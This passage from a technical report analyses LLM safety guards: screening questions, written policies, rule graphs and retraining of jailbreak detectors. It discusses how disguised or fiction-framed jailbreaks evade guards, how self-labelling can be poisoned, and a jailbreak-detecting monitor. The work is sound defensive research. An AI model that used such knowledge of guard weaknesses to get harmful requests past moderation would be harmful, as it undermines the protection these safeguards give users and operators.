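The best evidence for the method is the graph score's AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is 0.9575 on ToxicChat and 0.8934 on WildGuardMix, a good result for a 4-billion-parameter model with no training in moderation.

Lee and colleagues give no AUC for the single question, and it may be just as high. Guo and colleagues found a median AUC of 0.886 with one question per benchmark. This shows that one question can rank inputs well, but it isn't a baseline for QGuard because their model and tasks were different.

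### Where a new question could have made a difference

Testing whether diversifying the questions keeps a guard up to date requires changing the list and checking how the guard does on prompts it handled badly with the old one. Lee and colleagues didn't vary the number of questions, compare older prompts with newer ones or add a question for an unfamiliar attack family. Their text datasets date from 2023 and 2024, so they contain none of the "latest" prompts of mid-2025.

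In the image test, QGuard's recall was only 23% on requests for financial advice, which that benchmark counts as harmful. Llama Guard 3 Vision's was 8%. None of QGuard's published example questions mentions financial advice. Adding one that does and rerunning the test would have shown whether a single question can raise recall on these requests, and how many harmless requests about money the guard would then block.

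The paper's overview diagram numbers its question groups up to 13, including ones for illegal activities and hate speech, while the experiments use four. If the larger set exists, comparing it with the smaller one would be an obvious next step.

### Averaging several wordings

"Diversifying" can mean rewording a question that the guard already asks or adding one about a harm that it doesn't yet cover. Rewording reduces noise. If the wording of one question makes the model's answer slightly wrong, other wordings may produce errors in the opposite direction, and averaging the answers will cancel some of them.

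Suppose an operator averages K wordings of a question. Each answer has an error with variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two wordings. The variance of the average is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / K)

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) derives the variance of a sum of correlated votes, and dividing that variance by K² gives the formula. The part that depends on K shrinks as the operator adds wordings, but the errors that all the wordings share remain. With ρ at 0.6, five wordings reduce the variance to 0.68σ² and 35 reduce it to 0.61σ², but it can't fall below 0.60σ² however many the operator adds.

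To turn this into recall, assume that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts form two bell curves of the same width, and that their averages are three standard deviations apart with a single wording. Assume also that the operator sets the threshold for a false positive rate of 1%.

| Wordings averaged | Variance of the error, ρ = 0.6 | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 75 |
| 5 | 0.68σ² | 91 |
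| 10 | 0.64σ² | 92 |
| 35 | 0.61σ² | 93 |

In this example, the first four extra wordings are well worth adding, but the next thirty raise recall by 2 points and require seven times as many questions.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Lee and colleagues don't report the correlation between QGuard's answers, so 0.6 is only an illustration. Studies of panels of language models, which researchers use to judge other models' output, give some idea of how strongly errors can overlap. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a handy conversion, in which N votes with error correlation ρ are worth

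N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. Eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6. At 0.6, 35 votes are worth only 1.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judge models were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of about 0.2. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, which implies a correlation between 0.33 and 0.44. It also reports almost no benefit from adding judges beyond five.

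Those panels used different models, while QGuard puts all its questions to one model, which probably makes the errors on different questions overlap more. Varying the prompt style doesn't necessarily help, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that errors remained correlated across prompt styles.

An operator can measure how much the questions overlap by correlating their answers on a few hundred labelled prompts. The operator has to calculate the correlation separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Pooling the two groups would make good questions look redundant, because they all tend to get "yes" for harmful prompts and "no" for harmless ones.

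### What rewording does to the verdicts

Rewording a question can also shift every answer in the same direction, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. That fell to 49% when the researchers paraphrased the policy in its instructions, and to 33% when they instead swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". The model missed at most 3% of the harmful prompts in all three cases. The paraphrase had little effect on Qwen2.5 7B, which wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless prompts before it and 24% after.

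The wording of the instructions also affects how a model judges responses. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 instructions for the same judge. Depending on the instruction, the judge marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful. Across six models, the gap between the highest and lowest rates averaged 13.4 percentage points over all 12 instructions and 10.8 points when only the surface wording changed. Asking narrow questions instead of a broad one made much less difference.

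To measure how far this applies to dedicated guards, Young ran five of them on his 1,445 prompts with seven instruction templates. Six of the templates belonged to particular guards, and the seventh was minimal and generic.

| Guard | Accuracy with its own template (%) | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 1.0 |
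| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 60.2 | 59.1 | 62.4 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.4 | 54.3 | 61.1 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 63.2 | 48.6 | 69.3 | 20.7 |

None of the guards did best with its own template. The differences for the first two are small enough to be chance, but ShieldGemma's are not. ShieldGemma's differences may still be poor evidence of how well it tells harmful prompts from harmless ones. A guard that blocked every one of Young's prompts would have an accuracy of 65%, so a template that only made ShieldGemma block more readily could have raised its accuracy a lot. Recall and the false positive rate for each template would show whether this happened, but Young gives only accuracy.

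Stability across templates is a poor reason to expect a guard to cope with new prompts, although Young suggests it may indicate how well a guard generalizes. Of the five guards, Qwen3Guard and the Granite model were the most stable, but their recall fell the most between the public prompts and his new ones. They also started with the highest recall and had more room to fall, so their larger drop doesn't show that stability is bad.

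Young tested the templates one at a time and never combined their verdicts. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reports results for averaging a model's probabilities over 15 wordings of a safety question about images. It compares the average with a constant guess, the share of unsafe images in the training data, using log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes. The average beat the constant for six of seven models on the first dataset, but for only two on a second, unfamiliar dataset. The models may still have ranked the unfamiliar images well, since log loss depends on calibration.

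### Covering a harm that the guard missed

A question about a new harm helps in a different way, by giving the guard information it didn't have. For example, if no existing question covers tax fraud, the correct answer to all of them may be "no", and rewording them won't help.

A plain average would barely register it, since a certain "yes" to one question out of 36 adds just 0.028. Blocking on any "yes" preserves the signal but lets false positives add up. For ten questions with independent errors and a false positive rate of 1% each, the guard's rate is

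1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) puts the combined error rate between that of the worst single classifier and the sum of all the classifiers' rates, however much their errors overlap. For the ten questions, that means between 1% and 10%.

The operator can bring the total false positive rate back to 1% by raising each question's threshold until that question's rate is about 0.1%. But each question then misses more harmful prompts. The next table uses the same bell curves as before and assumes that the total false positive rate is 1%, that the ten questions make independent errors, and that only one question covers the harm in the prompt.

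| Rule | Recall for a harm that one question covers (%) |
|---|---|
| Ask only the relevant question | 75 |
| Ask all ten, block on any "yes" | 47 |
| Ask all ten, block on two or more "yes" answers | 11 |
| Ask all ten, block on a high average | 8 |

Blocking on any "yes" is clearly the best way to combine ten questions about different harms, but the nine irrelevant questions lower recall by 28 points. Each new question therefore has to catch enough additional harm to justify the stricter thresholds on the old ones. In the shift-detection study, which used the any-alarm rule to spot changes in incoming traffic, the best single classifier detected 46 of 49 changes. The best pair detected 48, and adding a third classifier detected no more. The researchers didn't correct the thresholds for the number of classifiers, so even the pair's gain may be overstated.

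Requiring several "yes" answers reduces false positives sharply. If the ten questions keep their individual rates of 1%, only 0.4% of harmless prompts will wrongly get two or more "yes" answers. *Schützen* (2026), which evaluates the safety of answers in Bulgarian and German, uses a similar rule. Its checklist allows one to four violations in categories with three to eight criteria, because failing an answer for a single violation was too strict. *Schützen* set these limits by comparing the results with human judgments. Such a rule suits overlapping criteria, since a really harmful answer will violate several. If each question covered a different harm, the rule would let most harmful prompts through.

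Based on the arithmetic, a guard should probably combine the answers in two stages. It would first average the answers to a few wordings of the question about each harm, then block the prompt if any harm's average exceeded the threshold for that harm. QGuard's graph instead adds up the scores of its question groups. The two-stage method still needs testing on real prompts, where errors are neither independent nor normally distributed.

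Such a test should run the whole guard, because adding up the error rates of its parts can be misleading. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines seven jailbreak defences, combined so that a prompt is refused if any one of them refuses it. From the defences' individual results, the researchers expected the combination to refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but when they ran it, it refused 83%. Two of the defences alter the prompt or the chat model's instructions, which affected what the others did. Screening questions might interfere with each other in this way if they share one query, but they can't if each is asked in a separate query.

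### Later tests of question lists

Guo and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test of question lists. On 44 benchmarks covering failures such as jailbreaks, deception and privacy violations, they compared a general template with questions tailored to each benchmark. The tailored questions included rubrics and sets that split one judgment into parts. For each benchmark, they tried 15 to 40 ways of asking and combining the questions. They picked the best option on half of the examples and scored it on the other half, to avoid rewarding lucky choices.

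Tailoring raised the AUC by a median of 0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.015. Picking and scoring on the same examples would have inflated the result by 0.008, more than the gain itself. An operator who tries dozens of questions and keeps those that score best on one test set will also get an inflated result.

However, the general template already named the failure to look for, such as sycophancy, and briefly described it. The result therefore shows that elaborate wording adds little once a question covers the right failure. It doesn't show what happens when no question on the list covers the harm that is present.

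Guo and colleagues also found that a guard should keep the answers as probabilities until the end. Rubrics that first rounded each answer to "yes" or "no" at a threshold of 0.5 did worse than the best direct question on nine of ten benchmarks, with a median loss of 0.137 in AUC. Rounding an answer of 0.45 down to "no" discards the model's uncertainty.

Work outside safety is more encouraging about asking different questions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares 12 different prompts for checking proofs with the best single prompt repeated 12 times. The varied set did better, even though the researchers favored the repeated prompt by choosing its voting threshold after seeing the results. Merging all 12 into one long prompt worked about as well as the basic prompt, so an operator shouldn't assume that putting all the screening questions in one query will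 save money without reducing accuracy.

*Model Capability Dominates* reaches the opposite conclusion for solving competition problems, where mixing strategies didn't help. Changing the prompt moved scores by about 2 points, while a larger and a smaller model differed by 8. Screening a prompt is more like checking a proof than solving a problem, so the positive result is somewhat more relevant to guards.

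It is unclear whether varying the questions works better than varying the models. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025), one model voting over several wordings of ordinary yes-or-no questions usually came close to or beat its best single wording. Votes over different models mostly did better than the worst model but worse than the best. For harmful content, *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) reports that combining detectors built on different models raised average F1 slightly, from 86.7 to 87.7. That was the best of 11 combinations, so part of the gain may be luck.

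None of these studies adds a question in response to a new attack and then tests whether the guard catches that attack. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed list of five questions against 13 attack families. The list flagged 27% of harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones. The guard in *SRD-GUARD* (2026) uses several models to score several rewritten versions of the user's prompt, so it varies the input rather than the questions. Its planned tests use jailbreak methods that are already public.

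### Sending each prompt to a specialized guard

Irrelevant questions use computation and produce false positives, so a guard could first select which kinds of harm to check for. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, RouteGuard, which uses fine-tuned models instead of questions. A router processes the conversation and sends it to one or more of five small expert guards, which cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. If the router detects no risk, the conversation passes without going to an expert.

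The researchers trained and tested the system on 32,460 conversations from nine datasets, which they relabelled using a single set of 15 harm categories. They kept two of the datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, out of training. The table gives the F1 for detecting unsafe conversations. The other guards are single models that the researchers fine-tuned on the same data.

| Guard | F1 on sources used in training | F1 on sources left out of training |
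|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard-8B | 91.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.3 | 36.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 90.9 | 65.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5 | 66.1 |

RouteGuard's router and experts are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3Guard, so its large lead over the single Qwen3Guard on new sources suggests that dividing the work helped. But it was only 0.2 points ahead of Llama Guard, the best single model, so an operator who needs only a safe-or-unsafe verdict would gain very little from it. RouteGuard's lead was larger at naming the type of harm, where it scored 53.0 on the new sources and Llama Guard scored 46.4.

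In one experiment, which bears on the difference between rewording and coverage, Mo and colleagues replaced the specialists with five general guards that differed only in their random training seed. With a small router, consulting two of the general guards did slightly better than using the specialists on one measure. With a larger router, the specialists were ahead and the general guards barely improved, since a router can add little when its experts have all learned roughly the same things.

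Mo and colleagues also added the five areas one at a time, treating each as a newly discovered threat. For each new area they trained an expert, left the existing experts unchanged and updated the router. RouteGuard kept more of its ability to identify older harms than a single guard that was fine-tuned repeatedly. However, the comparison gave RouteGuard an advantage, because its router trained on a 20% sample from all areas at each step, while the single guards seem to have trained only on the new area. Including some old examples in their training might have helped them retain that ability too.

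Unlike a new screening question, a new expert needs labelled examples of the harm. The experiment used known harms from existing datasets, and Mo and colleagues say their tests on new sources don't cover rapidly emerging threats. If the router fails to recognize a new threat, no expert will screen the prompt and the system will let it through. Operators should regularly check a sample of the prompts that the router sends to no expert.

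## Changing a guard's written policy without retraining

Many guard models take their rules as text when they run, so an operator can change what they look for by editing a paragraph. Researchers have tested policy edits much more than edits to a list of screening questions. The two are closely related because the rule "do not give tax advice" and the question "Does the prompt ask for tax advice?" give a model nearly the same information.

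Adding text to a guard's written policy could help in two different situations. In the first, the guard has to apply a new rule to a plainly worded request, for instance when a shop decides that its chatbot must stop offering discounts. The operator can supply the missing rule. In the second, the guard has to recognize a familiar harm presented in a new way, such as a request for fraud advice inside a story. It's less obvious why more text would help here, because the guard already had the rule but didn't apply it to the reworded request.

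### How the rules reach the model

Llama Guard (Inan et al., 2023) introduced the approach that later guards followed, which is to include the written policy in the model's input. The input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories that describes what is and isn't allowed in each, an instruction to judge either the user's or the assistant's messages, the conversation, and the answer format. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, gives the numbers of the violated categories. An operator changes the policy by replacing the list.

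However, the model may not follow the new list. If every training example about weapons is labeled "unsafe", a model can learn to flag weapons without using the rules, and it will then keep flagging them after the operator deletes the weapons rule. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for text and images, describes this shortcut and warns that changing the policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model's judgments will change.

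The usual remedy is to train the model on the same text under different policies. Inan and colleagues randomly removed categories from the policy that an example didn't violate. For other examples, they removed every category the text violated and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorize them. The training data for *SingGuard* also include rules from outside the original list, with the label recomputed under each policy.

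QGuard's model had no moderation training, so it can't have learned the shortcut there, but the general safety training of chat models may teach a similar one. That could explain why an unrelated harmful prompt raised its score on the weapons question. An operator can test for this by asking a new question about prompts that are harmful in ways the question doesn't cover. If the answer is often "yes", the question is measuring general harmfulness.

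A newer design has the model reason about the policy before it answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two such open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. Mozilla.ai's page *gpt-oss-safeguard* documents its software for running them. The software puts the written policy in the system message, a standing instruction placed before the user's text, and the model's reply ends with a one-word verdict. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends the models to developers who have too few examples to train a classifier for each risk and can tolerate a delay. TechInformed reports that OpenAI also concedes that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks.

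### New rules and plainly worded requests

Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard with different category lists on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which has 1,680 prompts and its own definitions of harm. With its original list, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.837. Replacing the list with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions raised this to 0.847, and adding two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872.

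The first gain is small enough to be due to chance. It is also weak evidence about new harms, because Llama Guard had already trained on hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, which make up most of OpenAI's list. The new text mainly moved the boundaries of these familiar categories. The examples, which included harmless texts that resembled harmful ones, helped more than the descriptions. An operator could likewise add one or two borderline examples below a screening question.

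*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test, DynaBench. It has 543 conversations between users and business chatbots, each with a policy of 1 to 91 rules, and the guard must decide whether the chatbot broke any of the rules. Many rules concern business rather than safety, such as a ban on discounts or a 60-day limit on returns, and none of the test rules appear in the training data. The table compares F1 scores on DynaBench with the average over six ordinary safety tests.

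| Model | Six safety tests (F1) | DynaBench (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 54.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, a general model | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, a general model | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.1 | 73.1 |

Llama Guard 3 accepts custom rules but clearly didn't apply the ones in this test. The test disadvantaged it somewhat, because Hoover and colleagues put the whole policy into one extra category below its 14 standard ones. The two general models did far better than the dedicated guards, which gives some support to QGuard's choice of a general model.

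These F1 scores need the same caution as others in this report. Hoover and colleagues wrote both violating and compliant conversations. If about half of the 543 conversations break a rule, a guard that flagged every conversation would score about 67, so 73 is a modest result. Some of the gap between general models and guards may come from how readily each flags a conversation.

Better evidence comes from training one model, Qwen3-4B, on different data. It scored 26.7 on DynaBench before training, 33.3 after training on ordinary safety data, and 75.4 after training on DynaBench's varied rules. The rule-trained model also improved on WildGuard's safety test, from 41.0 to 68.0, although its training rules included no list of harms. Learning to apply many different rules seems to help with safety much more than learning about harms helps with new rules.

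DynaGuard-8B's error rate varied greatly with the kind of rule. It was wrong on 1.4% of cases with industry-specific rules, but on 53% of those that required counting, 61% of those with multi-clause rules, and 73% of those that required factual knowledge. This is a good reason for operators to give each screening question a single condition. For example, a rule against quoting prices to customers who haven't logged in could become one question about prices and another about the login, with ordinary code to combine the answers.

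### One rule per query or many

Llama Guard and DynaGuard receive the whole list of rules in one query, while ShieldGemma checks one policy at a time and QGuard asks one question at a time. A single query for all the rules is simpler to run, but the model has to apply every rule at once and may miss one.

Hoover and colleagues evidently expected this. When they used GPT-4o to label their training data, they had it judge each rule separately, because they consider general models best at judging one rule at a time. They give no figures for that claim, but they do report the longest policy each model could handle before its accuracy on DynaBench fell below 50%:

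| Model | Longest policy handled |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28 rules |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 rules |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | 35 rules |
| DynaGuard-4B and 8B | 91 rules, the longest in the test |

An accuracy of 50% is about chance, so the general models must have been doing poorly well before 28 rules. The trained 4B and 8B models did much better. But the test used different conversations for long and short policies and had few very long policies, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of rules.

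OpenAI's figures don't isolate it either. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a test that supplies several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the model gets the label right under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. That sounds dreadful, but a strict test like this produces low scores even if the policies don't interfere with each other. If a model labels each policy correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, it gets all k labels right with probability

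aᵏ

A total of 46% would require about 86% accuracy on each policy if there were five policies, or 93% if there were ten. To measure how much accuracy is lost when policies share a prompt, a tester would have to run the same policies on the same texts, once together and once separately.

For now, separate questions are the safer choice for a guard like QGuard, and they need not take much more compute. With prefix caching and the user's input placed first, the model processes no more tokens for separate questions than for a single prompt containing them all.

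### Known harms in a new disguise

Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, come closest to separating new rules from new ways of disguising harmful prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, to reason step by step about a list of 18 harm categories before giving a verdict. They used about 10,000 public examples and rewarded the model for correct verdicts in the required format, regardless of its reasoning.

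Zheng and colleagues then tested the guard on WildGuardTest, which was not in its training data. Each prompt in WildGuardTest is labelled either plain or adversarial, and adversarial prompts hide or disguise the request. They ran the test once with RSafe's own category list and once with the list that WildGuardTest's labellers had used. Switching to the labellers' list raised F1 from 0.845 to 0.899 on plain prompts and from 0.668 to 0.717 on adversarial ones. They conclude that a tailored list makes the guard more robust on both kinds of prompt.

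The two gains look almost equal, but they come from different changes. Zheng and colleagues publish accuracy, F1 and the number of harmful and harmless prompts, which is enough to work out recall and the false positive rate:

| Prompts | Category list | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | RSafe's own | 77 | 4 |
| Plain | The test set's | 86 | 5 |
| Disguised | RSafe's own | 52 | 3 |
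| Disguised | The test set's | 62 | 8 |

With the new list, the guard improved on plain prompts, catching about 40 more of the 412 harmful ones and wrongly blocking only a handful more of the 489 harmless ones. On disguised prompts, it caught 34 more of the 337 harmful ones but wrongly blocked 37 of the 451 harmless ones, up from 12. Much of the gain on disguised prompts could come from the guard blocking more prompts overall, as it would with a lower threshold.

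(The published figures aren't fully consistent. The accuracies on the two kinds of prompt imply 85.5% for the whole set under the new list, while the paper gives 84.5%, so the rates for that list are approximate.)

It's also doubtful that the new list covered new harms. Zheng and colleagues illustrate its benefit with a role-play request for quotations denying climate change, which RSafe passed under its own list and blocked under the test set's. They attribute this to a missing category, but RSafe's own list includes "Misinformation & Manipulation", so the harm was already covered and only the wording of the category had changed. RSafe's list also includes privacy, which covers their other example, a question about Superman's home address. RSafe answered "unsafe" to that question under both lists, even though it gave no objection to the question in its written reasoning under its own list.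 The "unsafe" label is also debatable, since Superman is fictional and has no privacy to protect.

These results suggest that a better-worded screening question can raise recall somewhat, even for disguised requests, if it names the harm. False positives rose on harmless prompts with the same kinds of disguise, so the operator should check the new question on those. A question about the disguise itself, such as whether the prompt is framed as fiction, would probably be worse. Bassani and Sanchez found that guards that treat a disguise as unsafe also block harmless text in that disguise.

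Training improved RSafe's F1 scores only modestly. With the same instructions but no training, the underlying model scored 0.668 on ToxicChat, 0.758 on OpenAI's dataset and 0.819 on Aegis. The training data included examples from ToxicChat and Aegis, yet training raised these scores only to 0.728, 0.764 and 0.849. A general model can evidently apply a written list of harms fairly well without special training. However, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that RSafe can reason only as well as the model it is built on, and that a custom policy helps only if the user can name the harm to look for.

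### Linking categories by logical rules

Rules can also describe how harms relate to each other. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) takes scores for individual categories from existing guards and connects them with weighted rules such as "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm" and "self-harm implies unsafe". The guard assigns a probability to every combination of true and false for the categories and the overall verdict, with higher probabilities for combinations that obey the rules. It then adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which the prompt is unsafe.

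For a single category that implies "unsafe", their formula simplifies to

new score = u / (u + (1 − u) × (1 − c + c × e⁻ʷ))

Here u is the guard's original score for "unsafe", c is the score for the category and w is the weight of the statement. If several unconnected categories each imply "unsafe", the formula has one bracket (1 − c + c × e⁻ʷ) for each, multiplied together. With a weight of 2, it gives the following results:

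| Original score for "unsafe" | Category scores | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | One category at 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | Ten categories at 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 0.48 | Ten categories at 0.05 | 0.59 |

This works much better than QGuard's graph for a guard with one question per harm, because a single certain "yes" can push a prompt over the threshold. But if the weights are positive, such statements can only raise the "unsafe" score. In the last row, ten weak signs of harm together change the verdict from safe to unsafe at a threshold of 0.5.

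That complicates Kang and Li's claim of robustness to jailbreaks. They compared their logical rules with a simpler method that takes the highest score from the same category detectors. Under six attacks, the simpler method caught an average of 74.7% of harmful prompts, and the logical rules caught 98.7%. But the test used a fixed threshold of 0.5 and contained no harmless prompts. Even without an attack, the logical rules raised the share caught from 88.3% to 100%, so they made the guard stricter in general. The results therefore don't show how much better the guard became at recognizing disguised prompts.

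The results on ordinary datasets are more convincing because AUPRC doesn't depend on a threshold. Across six datasets, the logical rules had an average AUPRC of 0.869, compared with 0.816 for taking the highest detector score. Both methods used the same detectors, so the gain came from how the scores were combined.

Kang and Li also claim in their abstract that the guard can adapt to unseen categories "by simply editing the reasoning graph". In the experiment, they added hate, sexual content, harassment and violence one at a time, each with its own trained detector. The logical rules can't detect a harm that has no score. Combining the rules with a guard like QGuard is attractive because a new screening question would supply that score, but Kang and Li tested only trained detectors.

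An operator who tried it would need to group the questions, because 35 questions and an overall verdict have 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, combinations of true and false. Kang and Li's faster version handles groups of related categories one after another. With QGuard's groups of 5, 10, 10 and 10 questions, that leaves about 6,200 combinations.

Kang and Li also learned the weights without labelled prompts. They generated random category scores and labelled each made-up case unsafe if any category scored above 0.5. On ToxicChat and BeaverTails, this worked about as well as learning from real examples. The operator would still need labelled prompts to set the threshold.

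### Harms that are missing from the list

All these methods depend on someone noticing that a rule is missing. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a guard for text and images to flag missing rules itself. During training, they randomly removed harm categories from its list. If the correct category was gone, the guard had to label the harm as outside the list and suggest a name for it.

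Yu and colleagues used seven datasets to test whether a guard can tell if a harm is on its list of categories. They removed half of the categories from each dataset's list and gave the guard only unsafe inputs. The 7-billion-parameter ProGuard scored an F1 between 57 and 68 out of 100, compared with 32 to 57 for GPT-4o-mini and 15 to 43 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yu and colleagues explain that the two general models tended to force a harm into one of the remaining categories. QGuard's model seems to have done much the same when it gave a request about coercion a high score for hatred.

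ProGuard's lead is large, but its scores are not far above guessing. If half of the inputs fall outside the list, a guard that always answered "outside" would have an ordinary F1 of 67. The paper may instead average F1 over both answers, since its ToxicChat scores are far higher than other studies report for the same guards, and random guessing would then score about 50. The names ProGuard suggested were weaker still, with an average similarity score between 6 and 33 out of 100 against lists of acceptable names.

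This tests how well a guard sorts known harms, so it isn't evidence that a guard can apply a new rule or recognize a disguised harmful prompt. It does suggest that an operator could collect the blocked prompts that fit no existing question, read them and write questions for the harms that recur. That would mostly improve the explanations, though, because the guard already blocks those prompts. The harms that most need a new question are the ones the guard passes as safe, and the operator can find those only by reading a sample of the prompts it lets through.

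## Updating a guard as attacks change

An operator who reads a sample of the prompts that a guard lets through will sooner or later find an attack it missed. Fixing this takes the same five steps whether the operator edits a question or retrains a model:

1. Notice that the guard is missing a kind of attack.
2. Collect examples and label them, along with harmless prompts that resemble them.
3. Change the guard.
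4. Test the new version on the new attack, on every earlier attack and on harmless prompts.
5. Release the new version if it passes, and otherwise keep the old one.

Step 4 has to include the earlier attacks because retraining a guard on one attack can make it worse at catching others, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The operator therefore needs a permanent set of test prompts for each past attack and must keep those prompts out of the training data.

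### How quickly a frozen detector ages

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how fast a detector goes out of date. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the first month of data and ran it on the next nine. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

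That is a large relative increase, but missing 5.5% after nine months is still a good result. The dataset probably made it easier to achieve. To make about 3,000 of the jailbreaks, the researchers drew randomly from only 76 reusable texts and combined each draw with a different harmful request. Users had posted and voted on the texts at a website, and the researchers used the votes to estimate how often people used each text. Vote totals change slowly, so the attacks in the dataset do too.

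The data are also old, and the researchers left out multi-message attacks and attacks optimized by a program. They assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. A guard facing today's attackers could easily become outdated faster.

### Retraining on the guard's own labels

The frozen detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Weekly retraining with a human label for every prompt raised this to 99.7%. Weekly retraining on the detector's own verdicts also reached 99.7%, without any new human labelling.

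This self-labelling worked much worse when Piet and colleagues changed the set-up. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Set-up | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial data, weekly retraining | 98.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| One week of initial data, weekly retraining | 98.0 | 97.5 | 99.8 |
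| One week of initial data, monthly retraining | 98.0 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| Weekly retraining on only the most uncertain half of the data | 98.0 | 97.8 | not reported |
| A model a third of the size | 93.5 | 94.6 | 99.7 |
| Retraining only a final classification layer | 96.4 | 95.6 | 99.9 |

In four of the six rows, the detector did slightly worse after training on its own labels than without retraining. Most of these results come from single runs, so the small drops may be due to chance, but retraining on human labels helped every time. A detector that hasn't learned enough at the start will label some new attacks as harmless and then train on those wrong labels.

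Self-labelling would be harder on live traffic, where jailbreaks are rarer than the 17% in this dataset. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly label about 20 harmless prompts in the dataset as jailbreaks and correctly label nearly 3,900 real ones. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about half of those it labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless. An attacker could also send prompts designed to corrupt the retraining.

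Having people check every blocked prompt would remove the false positives from the training data. In that example the detector would block about 200 of every 100,000 prompts, which is few enough for people to read. Checking them wouldn't correct the labels on attacks that the detector missed.

### Noticing attacks without labels

Self-labelling also fails when an attack looks nothing like earlier ones. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on two automated attacks that weren't in the dataset. Of the prompts that drew a harmful response from a chat model, it caught 10% from one attack and 14% from the other.

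They therefore built a separate monitor that looks for what a jailbreak does instead of how it is worded:

1. A moderation service checks the chat model's responses, and the monitor keeps only the prompts that drew a harmful one.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
3. The monitor puts that text around ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small chat model.
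4. If the responses contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the same automated attacks. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful response and 81.5% of all attempts, at a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor is useful for finding new attacks for people to review. It is less suitable for blocking them because it needs the chat model's response first and, if one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, most of its alerts would be false. It also searches only for text that works with many harmful requests, so it will miss a disguise written for a single request.

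*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfamiliar prompts instead. In a preliminary test, Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 plain unsafe prompts. When the researchers disguised the same prompts in three ways, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%. The test included no harmless prompts, so it measured only recall.

Their own guard is a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers, f(x), and calculates how far that list is from the average for safe training prompts and from the average for unsafe ones. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

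d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

Here μ is the average for one class, and Σ describes how much the training prompts vary around their averages, so a difference counts for less if training prompts often differ in the same way. The guard treats a prompt as unfamiliar if the prompt is farther from both averages than almost all training prompts are from their nearest average.

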